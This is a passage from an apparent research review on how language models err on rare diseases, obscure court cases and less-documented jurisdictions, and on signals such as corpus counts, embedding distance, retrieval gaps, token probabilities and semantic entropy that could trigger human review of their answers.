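Models can also do well on rare diseases when the description is clear enough. Reese and colleagues cite an earlier study of 63 genetic conditions, each described in textbook style by a few characteristic features. The models included the right answer in their top ten 81% to 89% of the time, so they had evidently learned a good deal about the conditions. A vague or incomplete record may therefore justify escalation even if the suspected disease is well documented. A measure of data coverage based only on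 the disease's name would miss such cases.

### Models trained on rare diseases

More training text should reduce errors on rare diseases if a shortage of text causes them. Yang and colleagues built RareSeek-R1 by further training an open model on about 149,000 texts on rare diseases, including nearly 49,000 hospital records with confirmed diagnoses, and then on examples of diagnostic reasoning. On 283 cases from hospitals that had not contributed to the training, RareSeek-R1 ranked the right disease first 72% of the time, compared with 58% for OpenAI's GPT-5. The gap was much smaller on RareBench, a public set of 1,197 cases that mostly consist of key findings, where RareSeek-R1 scored 39% and GPT-5 scored 35%, with overlapping margins of error.

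A more informative experiment applied the same training to other general and medical models. Training on the rare-disease texts alone raised average accuracy by 11.8% on cases from the hospitals that supplied the training records, 9.6% on cases from other hospitals and 4.4% on RareBench. This comes close to testing the first premise directly, because the researchers added text and errors fell. Part of the gain may have come from learning how hospital notes are written, which would explain why it was smallest on RareBench, which contains no such notes.

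Much smaller models can improve even more. In *Multimodal integrated knowledge transfer to large language models through preference optimization*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters to imitate the rankings of a specialised program that diagnoses genetic diseases from facial photographs and clinical text. Their method, MINT, raised the share of patients whose disease was among the model's top ten diagnoses from 5% to 53%. But the specialised program covers only about 520 diseases, and doctors have identified more than 10,000 rare ones.

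Schumacher, Naik and Kannan (2025), in *Rare Disease Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models at Scale*, used a small model to suggest rare diseases to a general model, which then made its own list of diagnoses. This improved the general model's top-five accuracy by over 17% across more than 575 rare diseases. However, the small model was trained on simulated patient conversations, and real ones are likely to be less orderly.

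On cases from its own hospitals, the specialised model RareSeek-R1 was right more than 80% of the time for rare tumours but only 29% of the time for rare immune diseases. A hospital that released all of the model's rare-disease answers because their average accuracy was high would release many wrong answers about immune diseases.

### Famous and obscure court cases

In law, the most detailed evidence on obscurity comes from old models. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) tested the 2023 versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, none of which could look up cases. They sampled 5,000 cases from each level of the US federal courts: the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals and the district courts, where most federal cases begin. They used databases of facts about these cases to generate questions such as who wrote the majority opinion, what the citation is and whether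 the court affirmed or reversed the lower court's decision.

For five open-ended tasks, including stating a case's central holding, the databases had no answers to check against. Dahl and colleagues therefore asked each question twice and counted contradictions. A contradiction means at least one answer is wrong, but a model can repeat a wrong answer, so this method gives only a minimum error rate.

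On the questions with known answers, the models' error rates ran from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. Those percentages are a poor guide to current systems, but the pattern across cases is still useful. Errors were least frequent for the Supreme Court and most frequent for district courts. Part of this difference comes from the design of the test. When asked which court had decided a case, GPT-4 was wrong 0% of the time for the Supreme Court, 49% for the appeals courts and 83% for the district courts. The citation in the question reveals the level of the court, which leaves one possible answer for the Supreme Court, 13 for the appeals courts and 94 for the district courts, so Dahl and colleagues expected the task to be harder for lower courts.

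On another task the order reversed. When GPT-4 had to supply a case's citation after seeing a few examples, it was wrong for 69% of Supreme Court cases and 27% of district court cases, excluding any questions it declined to answer. Asking for a case's central holding is a fairer test, because the question is the same at every level and there is no short list to guess from. On that task, GPT-4's minimum error rate was 60% for the Supreme Court, 83% for the appeals courts and 77% for the district courts. With 100 cases per level, the difference between the appeals and district courts could be due to chance, but GPT-4 clearly did better on Supreme Court cases than on either.

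Dahl and colleagues also compared Supreme Court cases with one another. They measured prominence with PageRank, which scores a case highly when many heavily cited cases cite it. The models made fewer errors on more prominent cases, and for three of the four models, errors fell sharply from around the 90th percentile. Because the court and the questions were the same throughout, this is the best evidence in law that models are more accurate on cases that people write about more. It also suggests that a case being from the Supreme Court is not enough for models to answer reliably, since most of the court's cases are below that percentile.

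Age had a less regular effect. The models made the fewest errors on decisions from 1953 to 1969, when Earl Warren was Chief Justice, and more on the oldest and newest ones. Recent decisions have had less time to attract commentary. Among the appeals courts, the models did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally regard as the most influential. A trigger based on a court's prestige would therefore have been least likely to call a human for the appeals court where the models did worst.

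### The same problem in three cities

Most people with a legal problem need to know a rule that depends on where they live. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) took 100 requests for help from a legal advice forum on Reddit and removed anything that revealed the location. They then told GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro that each problem had arisen in Los Angeles, London or Sydney. The models had to answer the question, cite the exact provision and summarise it. Two qualified lawyers looked up the provisions and checked the summaries.

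The lawyers found errors in 45% of the responses for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. They found major errors in 24%, 37% and 46%, respectively. The facts were identical in all three cities, so vaguer or less detailed questions can't explain the higher error rate for Sydney.

| Responses with any error | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 43% | 48% | 41% |
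| Family | 43% | 55% | 56% |
| Crime and traffic | 41% | 55% | 68% |
| Housing | 55% | 61% | 79% |

In Australia, federal statutes govern most employment and family matters, while the state of New South Wales makes most of the rules on tenancies, crime and traffic. The models did about as well on employment in Sydney as in Los Angeles, but much worse on the subjects that state law governs. An error appeared in 39% of the responses that cited the federal Fair Work Act and in all 32 that cited the state's Residential Tenancies Act.

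For that last figure, Curran and colleagues scored the summary against the exact provision cited and did not directly score the practical answer. In one Los Angeles example, the model correctly stated that a landlord has 21 days to return a deposit, but the lawyers recorded a minor error because it cited the wrong subsection. Some Sydney tenants might likewise have received usable advice. But 61% of the Sydney housing responses contained a major error, against 29% in Los Angeles, so wrong subsections do not explain all the errors. Invented cases have turned up in court filings, but only 0.5% of the responses in this study cited a law that did not exist.

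Curran and colleagues suggest that websites may discuss California's laws more than those of New South Wales because California has 39 million people and New South Wales has 8 million. They had no access to the training data and claim only an association between place and errors. The structure of the law could also matter. California gathers much of its law into a few large codes, which may make the right law easier to find. The models cited only 37 different laws for Los Angeles, compared with 62 for Sydney and 78 for London. Tenancy law seems difficult in every city, since housing had the highest error rate in each.

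An advice service in Sydney could still use this pattern to set a stricter threshold for tenancy questions than for employment questions, but at these error rates a lawyer would have to check both. All three places are also large English-speaking cities, so the study does not cover questions as rarely documented as one about a county's notice rule.

### The size of the gap, and what narrows it

The effect of rarity varies widely across these comparisons. Across all four Chinese models, the final diagnosis was wrong for 11% of the COPD cases and 49% of the polychondritis cases, a gap of 38 percentage points. For Doubao alone, the gap was 11 points. The gap between Los Angeles and Sydney was 16 points overall, but there was none for employment law. The first premise therefore holds on average in both professions, with large exceptions. How much of each gap comes from scarce training text is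 uncertain, particularly in medicine.

Newer models make fewer errors on rare material, but they may improve faster on common material, so the gap between the two does not necessarily close. In Dahl and colleagues' results, for example, GPT-4 contradicted itself less often than GPT-3.5 about Supreme Court cases but more often about district court cases on all five open-ended tasks. On the central holding, its minimum error rate was 13 points lower for Supreme Court cases and 4 points higher for district court cases. The district court difference was no larger on two other tasks, and a difference of 4 points could be chance. On the remaining two, which asked how a case had reached the court and what happened to it afterwards, GPT-4's rate for district court cases was 18 points higher, more than chance would normally explain. These results provide no evidence that GPT-4 knew more about obscure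 cases than GPT-3.5 did, but they do not prove that it knew less, because a model can avoid contradicting itself by being vague.

Medicine looks more encouraging. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Rare Disease Diagnosis* (Gupta, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini and two Gemini 2.5 models on 176 cases from *House M.D.*, a television drama about a diagnostician. Accuracy ranged from 16% to 39%, with newer generations up to 2.3 times as accurate as older ones. Models already diagnose some common diseases, such as COPD, correctly nine times out of ten, so any large improvement on rare diseases must narrow the gap with those. The newest general model in these diagnostic tests is GPT-5, from 2025. Born and colleagues used later models in their hospital coding study, but recalling a code is a different task from making a diagnosis.

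Retrieval, in which a system looks up documents before it answers, helps by varying amounts. *Assessing and Enhancing Large Language Models in Rare Disease Question-answering* (2024) shows an average improvement of 8% for several open models when they could consult reports from the National Organization for Rare Disorders, an American patient organisation. In the MINT study, Wang and colleagues also tested retrieval without further training. It raised the small Llama model's top-ten accuracy from 5% to 30% on diseases in the MINT training set, but only from 20% to 24% on other diseases.

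For law, LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* summarises several later tests. In one from May 2024, two research tools that search legal databases, Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's assistant, gave flawed answers 17% and 33% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT-4. By July 2025, ChatGPT with web search was right 80% of the time in a test by the evaluation company Vals AI, about the same as the specialised tools. Searching also matters for law that has just changed. In a law school exam, OpenAI's o3 applied the *Chevron* doctrine, a rule on deference to government agencies, because its training data ended a month before the Supreme Court overruled the doctrine.

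Even with retrieval, accuracy in the Vals test fell by 14 points when the question required surveying the law in all 50 states. LLRX cites this drop as evidence both that AI tools struggle with less common jurisdictions and that they struggle with complex tasks. Either could be true, because such a survey includes small states with little published law and requires 50 answers instead of one.

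## Detecting thin data coverage

To decide which of today's answers to check, a hospital needs a signal it can compute for a single question before anyone knows whether the answer is right. Average error rates can't be used this way because they don't distinguish one question from another. Some signals estimate data coverage, on the theory that a model is less reliable where less text exists. A system can count phrases in the training corpus, measure how far a question is from familiar ones, look up public statistics such as publication counts, or check what a search of its own library returns.

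### Counting phrases in a training corpus

Training corpora can run to trillions of tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads), too many to scan for every question. A suffix array makes counting fast by sorting the corpus in advance. Suppose the whole corpus is "Acute porphyria causes pain. Drugs provoke acute porphyria attacks." Ignoring capitals and full stops, a program takes the text from each of the nine words to the end of the corpus and sorts the resulting strings alphabetically. The suffix array lists their starting positions in that order.

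| Row | Starting position | Text from that word on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | acute porphyria attacks |
| 2 | 1 | acute porphyria causes pain … |
| 3 | 9 | attacks |
| 4 | 3 | causes pain drugs … |
| 5 | 5 | drugs provoke acute … |
| 6 | 4 | pain drugs provoke … |
| 7 | 8 | porphyria attacks |
| 8 | 2 | porphyria causes pain … |
| 9 | 6 | provoke acute porphyria … |

Strings that begin with the same phrase are next to each other. To count "acute porphyria", the program finds the first and last rows that begin with it, here rows 1 and 2, so the count is 2. It finds each row by repeatedly halving the range of rows to search, which takes about 41 halvings even with 1.3 trillion tokens. "Provoke porphyria" has a count of zero, although the second sentence is about drugs that provoke porphyria attacks, because "acute" comes between those two words.

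*Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine built on this method. It needs 7 bytes of storage per token and can count a phrase in RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, in under 20 milliseconds on average.

For the porphyria question, counting how often the disease and a drug occur near each other is more useful than counting either name alone. *Counting Clues* (Jia, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports counts of this kind for exam questions that ask for the most likely diagnosis. In RedPajama, "polymyositis", an inflammatory muscle disease, occurs within 1,000 tokens of "muscle weakness" about 13,000 times, but never that close to "diminished motor strength", which means nearly the same thing. A trigger that relied on the second phrase would wrongly flag this symptom of the disease as undocumented.

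Jia and colleagues used the counts to choose among five candidate diagnoses. If C(d) is the count of diagnosis d, and C(d, x) is how often it occurs near symptom x, the score for a question with k symptoms is

score(d) = Σ log(C(d, x) + 0.001) − (k − 1) log(C(d) + 0.001)

The sum runs over the symptoms and favours diagnoses that often appear near them. The second term corrects for diagnoses that are common throughout the corpus. With counts from Dolma, another open corpus, this formula gave the right diagnosis for 46.7% of 719 questions, compared with 44.1% for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on Dolma.

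The two methods gave the same answer to 38.3% of the questions, and 64.7% of those answers were right. On the remaining questions, OLMo was right only about 31% of the time. A trigger that escalated every disagreement would have caught 76% of OLMo's wrong answers, but it would also have escalated 44% of its right ones. More than a third of the answers released without escalation would still have been wrong. The trigger also needs a short list of candidate answers, which exam questions include but doctors' questions usually don't.

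### How well counts predict wrong answers

Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, tested whether training-data counts can detect a model's wrong answers. They used two RedPajama models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and built a suffix array over 1.3 trillion tokens of the training corpus. The models answered general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and NQ-Open from memory, but read a passage before answering questions from CoQA.

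For each question, the researchers averaged the corpus counts of all sequences of one to five tokens. They also computed how often the last token of each sequence follows the ones before it in the corpus, and they asked GPT-4o to pick out key phrases to count. On the questions answered from memory, these measures of the question predicted errors with an AUROC of about 0.6, only slightly better than guessing. On CoQA they showed no measurable link with errors. The probabilities the model gave to the words of its own answer predicted errors better on all three sets.

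Answer counts had a less simple relationship to accuracy. Very frequent strings were often wrong because the model had produced stock text instead of a real answer. Below a certain frequency, more common answers were more likely to be correct. On CoQA, answer frequency was a strong sign of correctness, though less so under a looser definition of correct.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether adding counts to the model's own probabilities makes it easier to tell right answers from wrong ones. They trained decision trees, which sort answers through a series of yes-or-no tests. Half the answers were right and half were wrong, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives the accuracy for the larger model with trees up to seven tests deep.

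| Question set | Single cut-off on probability | Tree using probability | Tree using probability and counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 76.2% | 75.8% | 77.8% |
| NQ-Open | 64.2% | 55.2% | 73.3% |
| CoQA | 69.7% | 70.1% | 70.5% |

On NQ-Open, the tree with counts beat a single cut-off by about 9 points. It beat the tree that used only probability by 18 points, but that tree did worse than the cut-off, so the 9-point gain is the fairer measure. Results on this set varied widely between the five runs, with a standard deviation of 13 points for the cut-off and 7 for the tree with counts. On the other two sets, adding counts gained less than 2 points over the cut-off. With the 3-billion-parameter model and the looser definition of a right answer, adding counts reduced the tree's accuracy on NQ-Open from 57.6% to 54.8%.

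Some of the gain on NQ-Open had little to do with rare knowledge. One branch of a tree isolated 57 wrong outputs, and in the examples Zhang and colleagues give from that branch, the model wrote "Q:" instead of an answer. Counts helped because that string falls in a narrow frequency range, but a simple check for empty answers would also catch it.

The models date from 2023 and are far smaller than current ones, so these exact figures may not carry over. A more general limitation is that a trigger has to work without the right answer, so it can count only what is in the question and the draft, which may be wrong. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) reports correlations of 0.56 to 0.72 between counts and accuracy on clinical abbreviations, but it counted each abbreviation together with its correct meaning. The 2022 study of long-tail knowledge also used the right answers in its counts. This may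 partly explain why the link between training text and accuracy looks stronger in those studies than in Zhang and colleagues' test.

Choosing a phrase length is also difficult. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) measures how much of a song or book appears in a corpus, and ignores matches shorter than five words because they often occur by coincidence. But long sequences are often missing from the corpus even when they come from ordinary questions. In Zhang and colleagues' data, 44% of the five-token sequences in NQ-Open never occurred in the corpus, and neither did 55% of the key phrases, including "macos operating system". A trigger that fired whenever a key phrase was absent from the corpus would escalate many questions about well-documented subjects.

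Exact matching suits statutes better because their wording is fixed. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* computes the share of a text's words that fall inside a matching run of at least N words. A legal service could apply this to every section of a county code to find which ones the corpus contains word for word. But since the service would already have the code, it could also give the model the relevant section.

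### A trigger built on counts

In *QuCo-RAG*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a trigger from training-data counts, although it calls a search engine instead of a human. Before the model answers, a small program extracts the names in the question and averages their counts in the training corpus of OLMo 2, an open model. If the average is below 1,000, the system searches Wikipedia first. As the model writes, the program extracts the pairs of names that each sentence links and counts the 1,000-token windows of the corpus that contain both. If any pair has a count of zero, the system searches again and the model rewrites the sentence.

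The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 was tested on 1,000 questions that require combining several facts. It answered 20.1% correctly without searching and 23.7% with one search per question. With the check on names alone, it answered 27.6% correctly and averaged less than one search per question. It answered 30.2% correctly with the check on pairs alone and 32.7% with both checks.

The clearest evidence for counting how often names occur came from questions about rare names. When the names in a question occurred ten times or fewer, two rival systems that relied on the model's internal signals searched but scored almost the same as the model without search. Min and colleagues' counting system scored 10 to 17 points higher than the model without search. Min and colleagues suggest that the model lacks internal signals of its uncertainty about such names. However, the systems also wrote their search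 queries differently, so better queries may explain part of the advantage.

The medical result is harder to interpret. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, the method raised accuracy from 55.2% to 66.4%. But it searched 0.93 times per question on average, and the published comparison doesn't include a system that searches once for every question, so the gain may have come from searching itself rather than from choosing when to search.

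Both checks could fail on the porphyria question. Suppose "acute intermittent porphyria" occurs 500 times in the corpus and "epilepsy" 2 million times. The average is about a million, far above the threshold of 1,000, so the check on names would not fire. Using the lower count would fix this, but then any misspelled name could set off the trigger. If the draft names lamotrigine as safe, the check on pairs would not fire if even one page in the corpus lists lamotrigine as contraindicated, because that page contains both names. Min and colleagues leave the relation between the names out of the count because writers word it in so many ways, and they accept that a positive count doesn't prove a claim.

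Their system also tolerates false alarms that a hospital or law firm could not. If a text uses "NYC" and the program looks for "New York City", the count may be zero, so the system searches needlessly, which causes a slight delay. The same mistake in an oversight trigger would take up a doctor's or lawyer's time.

Storage is the other main constraint. Min and colleagues estimate that an index of OLMo 2's four trillion tokens takes 28 terabytes of disk space and about 100 hours to build on 128 processors, although searching it needs very little memory. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) uses a more compact index, 44% the size of the text. Some users may not need to build an index, because *The COUNT* (2026) comes with counts of word sequences for all of Dolma 3, a newer open training corpus. Users can look up how often a short phrase occurs in these counts, but not whether a disease and a drug appear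 in the same document.

### Distance from familiar questions

A trigger can also measure how much a question resembles known ones without counting its phrases. Language models convert text into embeddings, lists of numbers in which texts with similar meanings tend to be close together. Strong, Men and Noble (2024), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, computed the embedding h of a model's output by averaging the vectors g from its final layer over all K output tokens:

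h = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K) / K

Each vector contained 5,120 numbers. The system averaged the vectors and gave the result to a classifier, which estimated whether a medical report described a particular disorder. The system could pass uncertain cases to a clinician. A distance trigger would average the vectors for the question, then compare the result, z, with the embeddings of earlier questions instead of classifying it.

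The Mahalanobis distance is a standard way to do this:

D(z) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

Here μ is the average embedding of the earlier questions, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each number in the embedding varies and how the numbers vary together. The formula gives more weight to differences in directions where the earlier questions vary little. For example, if an embedding had only two uncorrelated numbers, with standard deviations of 3 and 1, a question 3 units from the average would have a distance of 1 if it differed only on the first number and 3 if it differed only on the second.

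The nearest-neighbour method measures the distance from z to the closest earlier question, or to the k-th closest so that one odd example doesn't decide the result. This works better than measuring distance from the overall average when questions form separate groups. If a hospital's past questions concern either drug doses or appointments, a question halfway between the two groups may lie near the average but far from every past question.

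In practice, both formulas would compare a new question with a few thousand past ones, perhaps the calibration set on which the hospital chose its threshold. The distance therefore shows whether a question differs from those the hospital has checked, not how much training text exists. That would be useful for a patient's question in Hindi written in Latin letters, or a tax question sent to a medical chatbot, even if the model answers both well.

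Embedding distance is much less useful when a question asks about a rare fact in ordinary words. A question about eviction notice in a small county may differ from the same question about Los Angeles only in the county's name, so the two embeddings would be very close even though far more text exists about Los Angeles. Distance can also wrongly flag a well-documented topic, because a badly misspelled question about metformin may lie far from other questions.

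Research on image models describes the same weakness. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that distance methods easily detect images unlike the training data but often miss those that resemble it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that more refined formulas can't fully solve this. Only a few of the numbers in an embedding help to identify unfamiliar inputs, and finding those numbers usually requires examples of such inputs. For the tenant's question, the useful numbers would be those that represent the county, but a distance formula also includes those that represent landlords and notice.

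### Proxies when the corpus is secret

Most companies don't publish the training data of their commercial models, so outsiders can't count phrases in it. They can count phrases in an open corpus instead, because large web corpora overlap heavily. Min and colleagues did this with OLMo 2's corpus and OpenAI's GPT-5-chat, and raised the model's accuracy on the same type of question from 50.1% to 59.7%, compared with 51.0% when it searched once for every question. But these questions came from Wikipedia, which almost every corpus includes, whereas a county code may be in only some companies' corpora.

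Public figures are easier to obtain. For medicine, the obvious choice is a register of how many people have each disease, but evidence conflicts on whether prevalence predicts accuracy. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) compared ultra-rare diseases with less rare ones and found that accuracy was about 16 percentage points higher for the less rare group. The gap was still 15 points between diseases with equal numbers of cases in the test collection, a rough measure of how much attention each disease had received. However, the paper also cites a 2026 study in which accuracy did not decline as diseases became rarer. That study attributed the differences it did find to how often PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, mentions each disease. *One Score, Two Decisions* does not claim to separate the effect of prevalence from that of training text.

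Publication counts are probably the better way to estimate data coverage, since they at least measure text. For similar reasons, *LUQ* (2024), a study of uncertainty in long answers, sorted diseases by Wikipedia page views, not by diagnosed cases. A disease with few patients, such as cystic fibrosis, can still be well known. Hospital records are an especially poor guide. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, the correlation between how often abbreviations appeared in hospital discharge notes and in an open training corpus was only 0.15, which could be due to chance. This fits the earlier finding that frequency in hospital notes barely predicted invented medical codes.

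For court decisions, a trigger could use citation counts. Dahl and colleagues' results on Supreme Court cases support this, but errors fell sharply only from around the 90th percentile of prominence. A threshold at the median would let through many answers about cases on which the models often made errors. Statutes and ordinances have no equally convenient measure. Jurisdiction can help, but it has to be combined with the area of law, since models did much worse on tenancy law in Sydney than in Los Angeles, but not on employment law.

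Citation and publication counts don't detect rules that changed after the model's training data ended. Wherever a county publishes its amendments, a service could detect these changes by automatically comparing the amendment dates with the date the training data ended. This test is less reliable for amendments made shortly before that date, because most of the training text would still give the old rule.

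All these proxies describe a whole disease, case or place, but a question usually concerns one detail. Thousands of papers may discuss a disease without mentioning whether a new anticonvulsant is safe for people who have it. Searching PubMed for the disease and the drug together would be more informative, though the search can miss papers that use synonyms, as a search of a training corpus can.

### Gaps in what a search finds

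When a chatbot answers from a library of guidelines or statutes, the training corpus matters less than whether the library covers the question. A trigger could fire when, for example, fewer than three documents match the question closely enough. It has to count close matches rather than all results, because a search for the ten best passages will usually return ten, even if none is relevant.

In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) measured how much a missing passage affects accuracy. A small model they trained scored 86.1 out of 100 when the search results included the passage with the answer, and 54.3 when they didn't. In a related test with a search over Wikipedia, it withheld only 10% to 13% of its answers. The researchers also trained a version in which placeholders replaced most names in the training text, so that it learned few facts about particular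 people and places. That version withheld 17% to 20% of its answers in the Wikipedia test. It scored 62.7 when the passage was missing, which was still 27 points lower than when the passage was included.

The researchers knew which passage contained the answer, but a trigger can rely only on the match score. A neighbouring county's eviction rule would match the tenant's question almost perfectly, even if it did not apply to the tenant.

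A question can also get a high match score when the library covers only part of it. A tenant may ask how much notice the landlord must give, whether an email counts as written notice, and whether weekends count. If the library answers only the first part, the search may still look successful. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) tested this in a small pilot. He wrote reference material for five three-part questions about UK immigration, studying abroad and software, then supplied it for one, two or all three parts. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, and Llama 3.1 8B, an open one, answered each of the 30 combinations five times.

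With no instruction on how to use the material, Claude made an unsupported claim on 71% of the parts that the material didn't cover, and Llama did so on 90%. The pilot counted a claim as unsupported even if it was true, so these are not error rates. When Mohammadi told the models to answer only from the material and to say so when it didn't cover a part, the rates fell to 0% for Claude and 6% for Llama. But with this instruction, Llama also withheld an answer on 7% of the parts that the material did cover. Claude never did so.

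This suggests a simple trigger that sends only the uncovered parts of a question to a lawyer. The model would need to label each part explicitly, because in the pilot silence also counted as correctly withholding an answer, and a program may not detect a missing part.

Such a trigger would not catch answers that exaggerate the material. Mohammadi found that most of the remaining mistakes were exaggerations, such as turning "most programmes require 6.5" into a fixed requirement of 6.5. Claude Haiku 4.5, which also judged the answers, found unsupported additions in 2% of its own answers to covered parts and 8% of Llama's. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found them in 17% and 19%. For uncovered parts, Sonnet put the rate of unsupported claims at 2% for Haiku and 9% for Llama, so the main result hardly changed. The pilot is very small, and one person wrote all the material and checked the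 judges by hand.

### Choosing between the signals

The signals differ most in the information they need and the errors they let through.

| Signal | What it needs | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus counts | The training corpus, or a similar open one | Terabytes of storage | False claims that link well-documented names |
| Embedding distance | Embeddings of past questions | Collecting questions that represent normal use | Rare facts asked in ordinary words |
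| Public proxies | Disease registers, publication or citation counts, amendment dates | Matching each question to the right entry | Obscure details of well-known subjects |
| Retrieval gaps | A searchable library | Keeping the library complete and current | Outdated or irrelevant documents that match well |

These triggers also raise different false alarms. A trigger based on counts can fire on an unusual synonym, and one based on distance can fire on unusual wording. A disease register can flag a rare disease that the model handles well. A retrieval trigger fires when the library lacks a document, even if the model learned the answer thoroughly in training. This last false alarm is often acceptable in law, because a lawyer would want to see the source anyway.

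For the tenant's question, retrieval combined with a date check is the most promising. The county code is the authority, so a service that holds the current section can check the answer against it. If the service doesn't hold that section, it has a clear reason to escalate to a human. Corpus counts would add little, since a county's name and the phrase "eviction notice" can both be common in a corpus that never included the rule.

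The porphyria question is harder because text is scarce and the sources also contradict each other on whether lamotrigine is safe. A search would find several documents that mention both the disease and the drug and closely match the question, so all four signals could indicate adequate coverage. A hospital would therefore also need a way to detect that its sources disagree.

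## Detecting the model's own uncertainty

A model trained on conflicting pages about porphyria may answer "lamotrigine" on one attempt and "gabapentin" on the next. A trigger could use this disagreement as a sign of uncertainty, even when a search finds plenty of documents. It could also use the probabilities the model assigns to its words, its stated confidence, or its activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer). Anyone with access to a chatbot can repeat a question or ask for a confidence score, but many companies don't release the probabilities or activations.

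### Token probabilities

At each step of writing an answer, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) turns these into one confidence score by averaging them over the T tokens of the answer:

c = (1/T) Σ P(gᵢ | g₁ … gᵢ₋₁)

Here P is the probability the model gave to token gᵢ after writing the tokens before it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "lamotrigine" consists of three tokens with probabilities of 0.50, 0.98 and 0.99. The average is 0.82, so the answer would pass a threshold of 0.80. But the first token, with a probability of only 0.50, determined which drug the model would name, and the other two just completed the word. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.49, which reflects the choice better, but this also penalises long answers because every extra token lowers the product.

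Both scores also depend on wording. If a model splits its probability between "30 days" and "one month", each phrase looks less certain than the meaning they share. Token probabilities are also not always available. Machcha and colleagues left OpenAI's reasoning models out of part of their medical study because OpenAI did not provide token probabilities for them at the time.

A high probability for a word also doesn't mean a high probability of disease. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, tested whether word probabilities could be used to estimate pre-test probability, the chance that a patient has a disease before a diagnostic test. They gave Mistral-7B and Llama 3 70B the age, vital signs and laboratory values of 660 hospital patients as text, and asked whether each patient had sepsis, an irregular heartbeat or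 congestive heart failure. The probabilities of "Yes" and "No" gave an average AUROC of 0.50, no better than guessing. The probabilities were also nearly the same for every patient, always between 0.323 and 0.337.

For sepsis, these probabilities had a calibration error of only 0.07, probably because 43% of the patients had sepsis, which isn't far from a third. As in Yona and colleagues' example, a well-calibrated score can still be useless for telling cases apart.

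Asking the models for a percentage did no better, with an AUROC of 0.51. A separate classifier trained on the models' embeddings did much better and nearly matched a conventional program on sepsis. The embeddings therefore contained useful information about the patients that the models' probabilities didn't reflect. The study measured how well the scores predicted disease, not whether they predicted the models' mistakes. Its results are a reason not to read these scores as medical risks, but they are only indirect evidence about oversight triggers.

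### Confidence stated in words

The simplest signal is a percentage the model writes after its answer. In *Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults* (Socrates, Wright and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o reviewed 626 medications taken by 92 emergency patients aged 65 or over. It first looked for published criteria that might justify stopping each drug, then decided whether they applied to the patient. Medical students did the same, and emergency physicians settled the disagreements.

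GPT-4o was good at finding relevant criteria but poor at applying them. Only 47% of its recommendations to stop a drug were right. It advised stopping a blood thinner in a patient with a recent clot, and a diuretic in a patient whose current electrolyte levels it did not have.

Socrates and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence could identify the cases that needed a human. After the model deferred some cases, they scored its remaining recommendations from 0 to 1, combining the share that were right with the share of needed recommendations the model made. Stated confidence gave scores of 0.58 to 0.69, depending on how many cases the model deferred. Sampling five answers for each drug and weighting each vote by its stated confidence raised the range to 0.62 to 0.73.

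Under this voting method, confidence in a recommendation never fell below 54.5%, even when the recommendation was wrong. There were only two options, to stop the drug or continue it, so the winner of a weighted vote always had at least half the total. A hospital that escalated only cases with confidence below 50% would therefore never escalate any. The more serious problem is that most scores were close to the top of the range, which made it hard to use them to tell good advice from bad.

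### Disagreement among repeated answers

A system can also ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and measure how much the answers differ. Semantic entropy does this by meaning. A second program groups the answers, placing two together if each implies the other. If a share p of the answers falls in each group, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ p ln p

Suppose a model drafts ten answers to the porphyria question, and five recommend lamotrigine, three gabapentin and two clonazepam. The entropy is H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03. The table compares this with two other invented sets of ten drafts.

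| Ten drafts | Shares by meaning | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Lamotrigine 5, gabapentin 3, clonazepam 2 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.03 |
| Lamotrigine 9, gabapentin 1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.33 |
| "14 days" 4, "two weeks" 3, "fourteen days" 3 | 1.0 | 0 |

All ten drafts in the last row give the same answer, but grouping them by exact wording would have produced 1.09, higher than for the porphyria question. Grouping by meaning removes that false alarm.

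Semantic entropy can still raise a false alarm when a question has several right answers. The Cape Town centre considers all three drugs in the first row apparently safe, so a model that recommended each in turn might be right every time. Producing ten drafts also takes roughly ten times as much computing as producing one. But the method uses only the text of the answers, so it works with any commercial chatbot.

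### Classifiers on internal activations

As a model processes a question, each layer turns every token into a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses one of these lists to estimate whether the model's answer is right. Researchers need access to the activations, and they train the probe on answers they have already marked as right or wrong.

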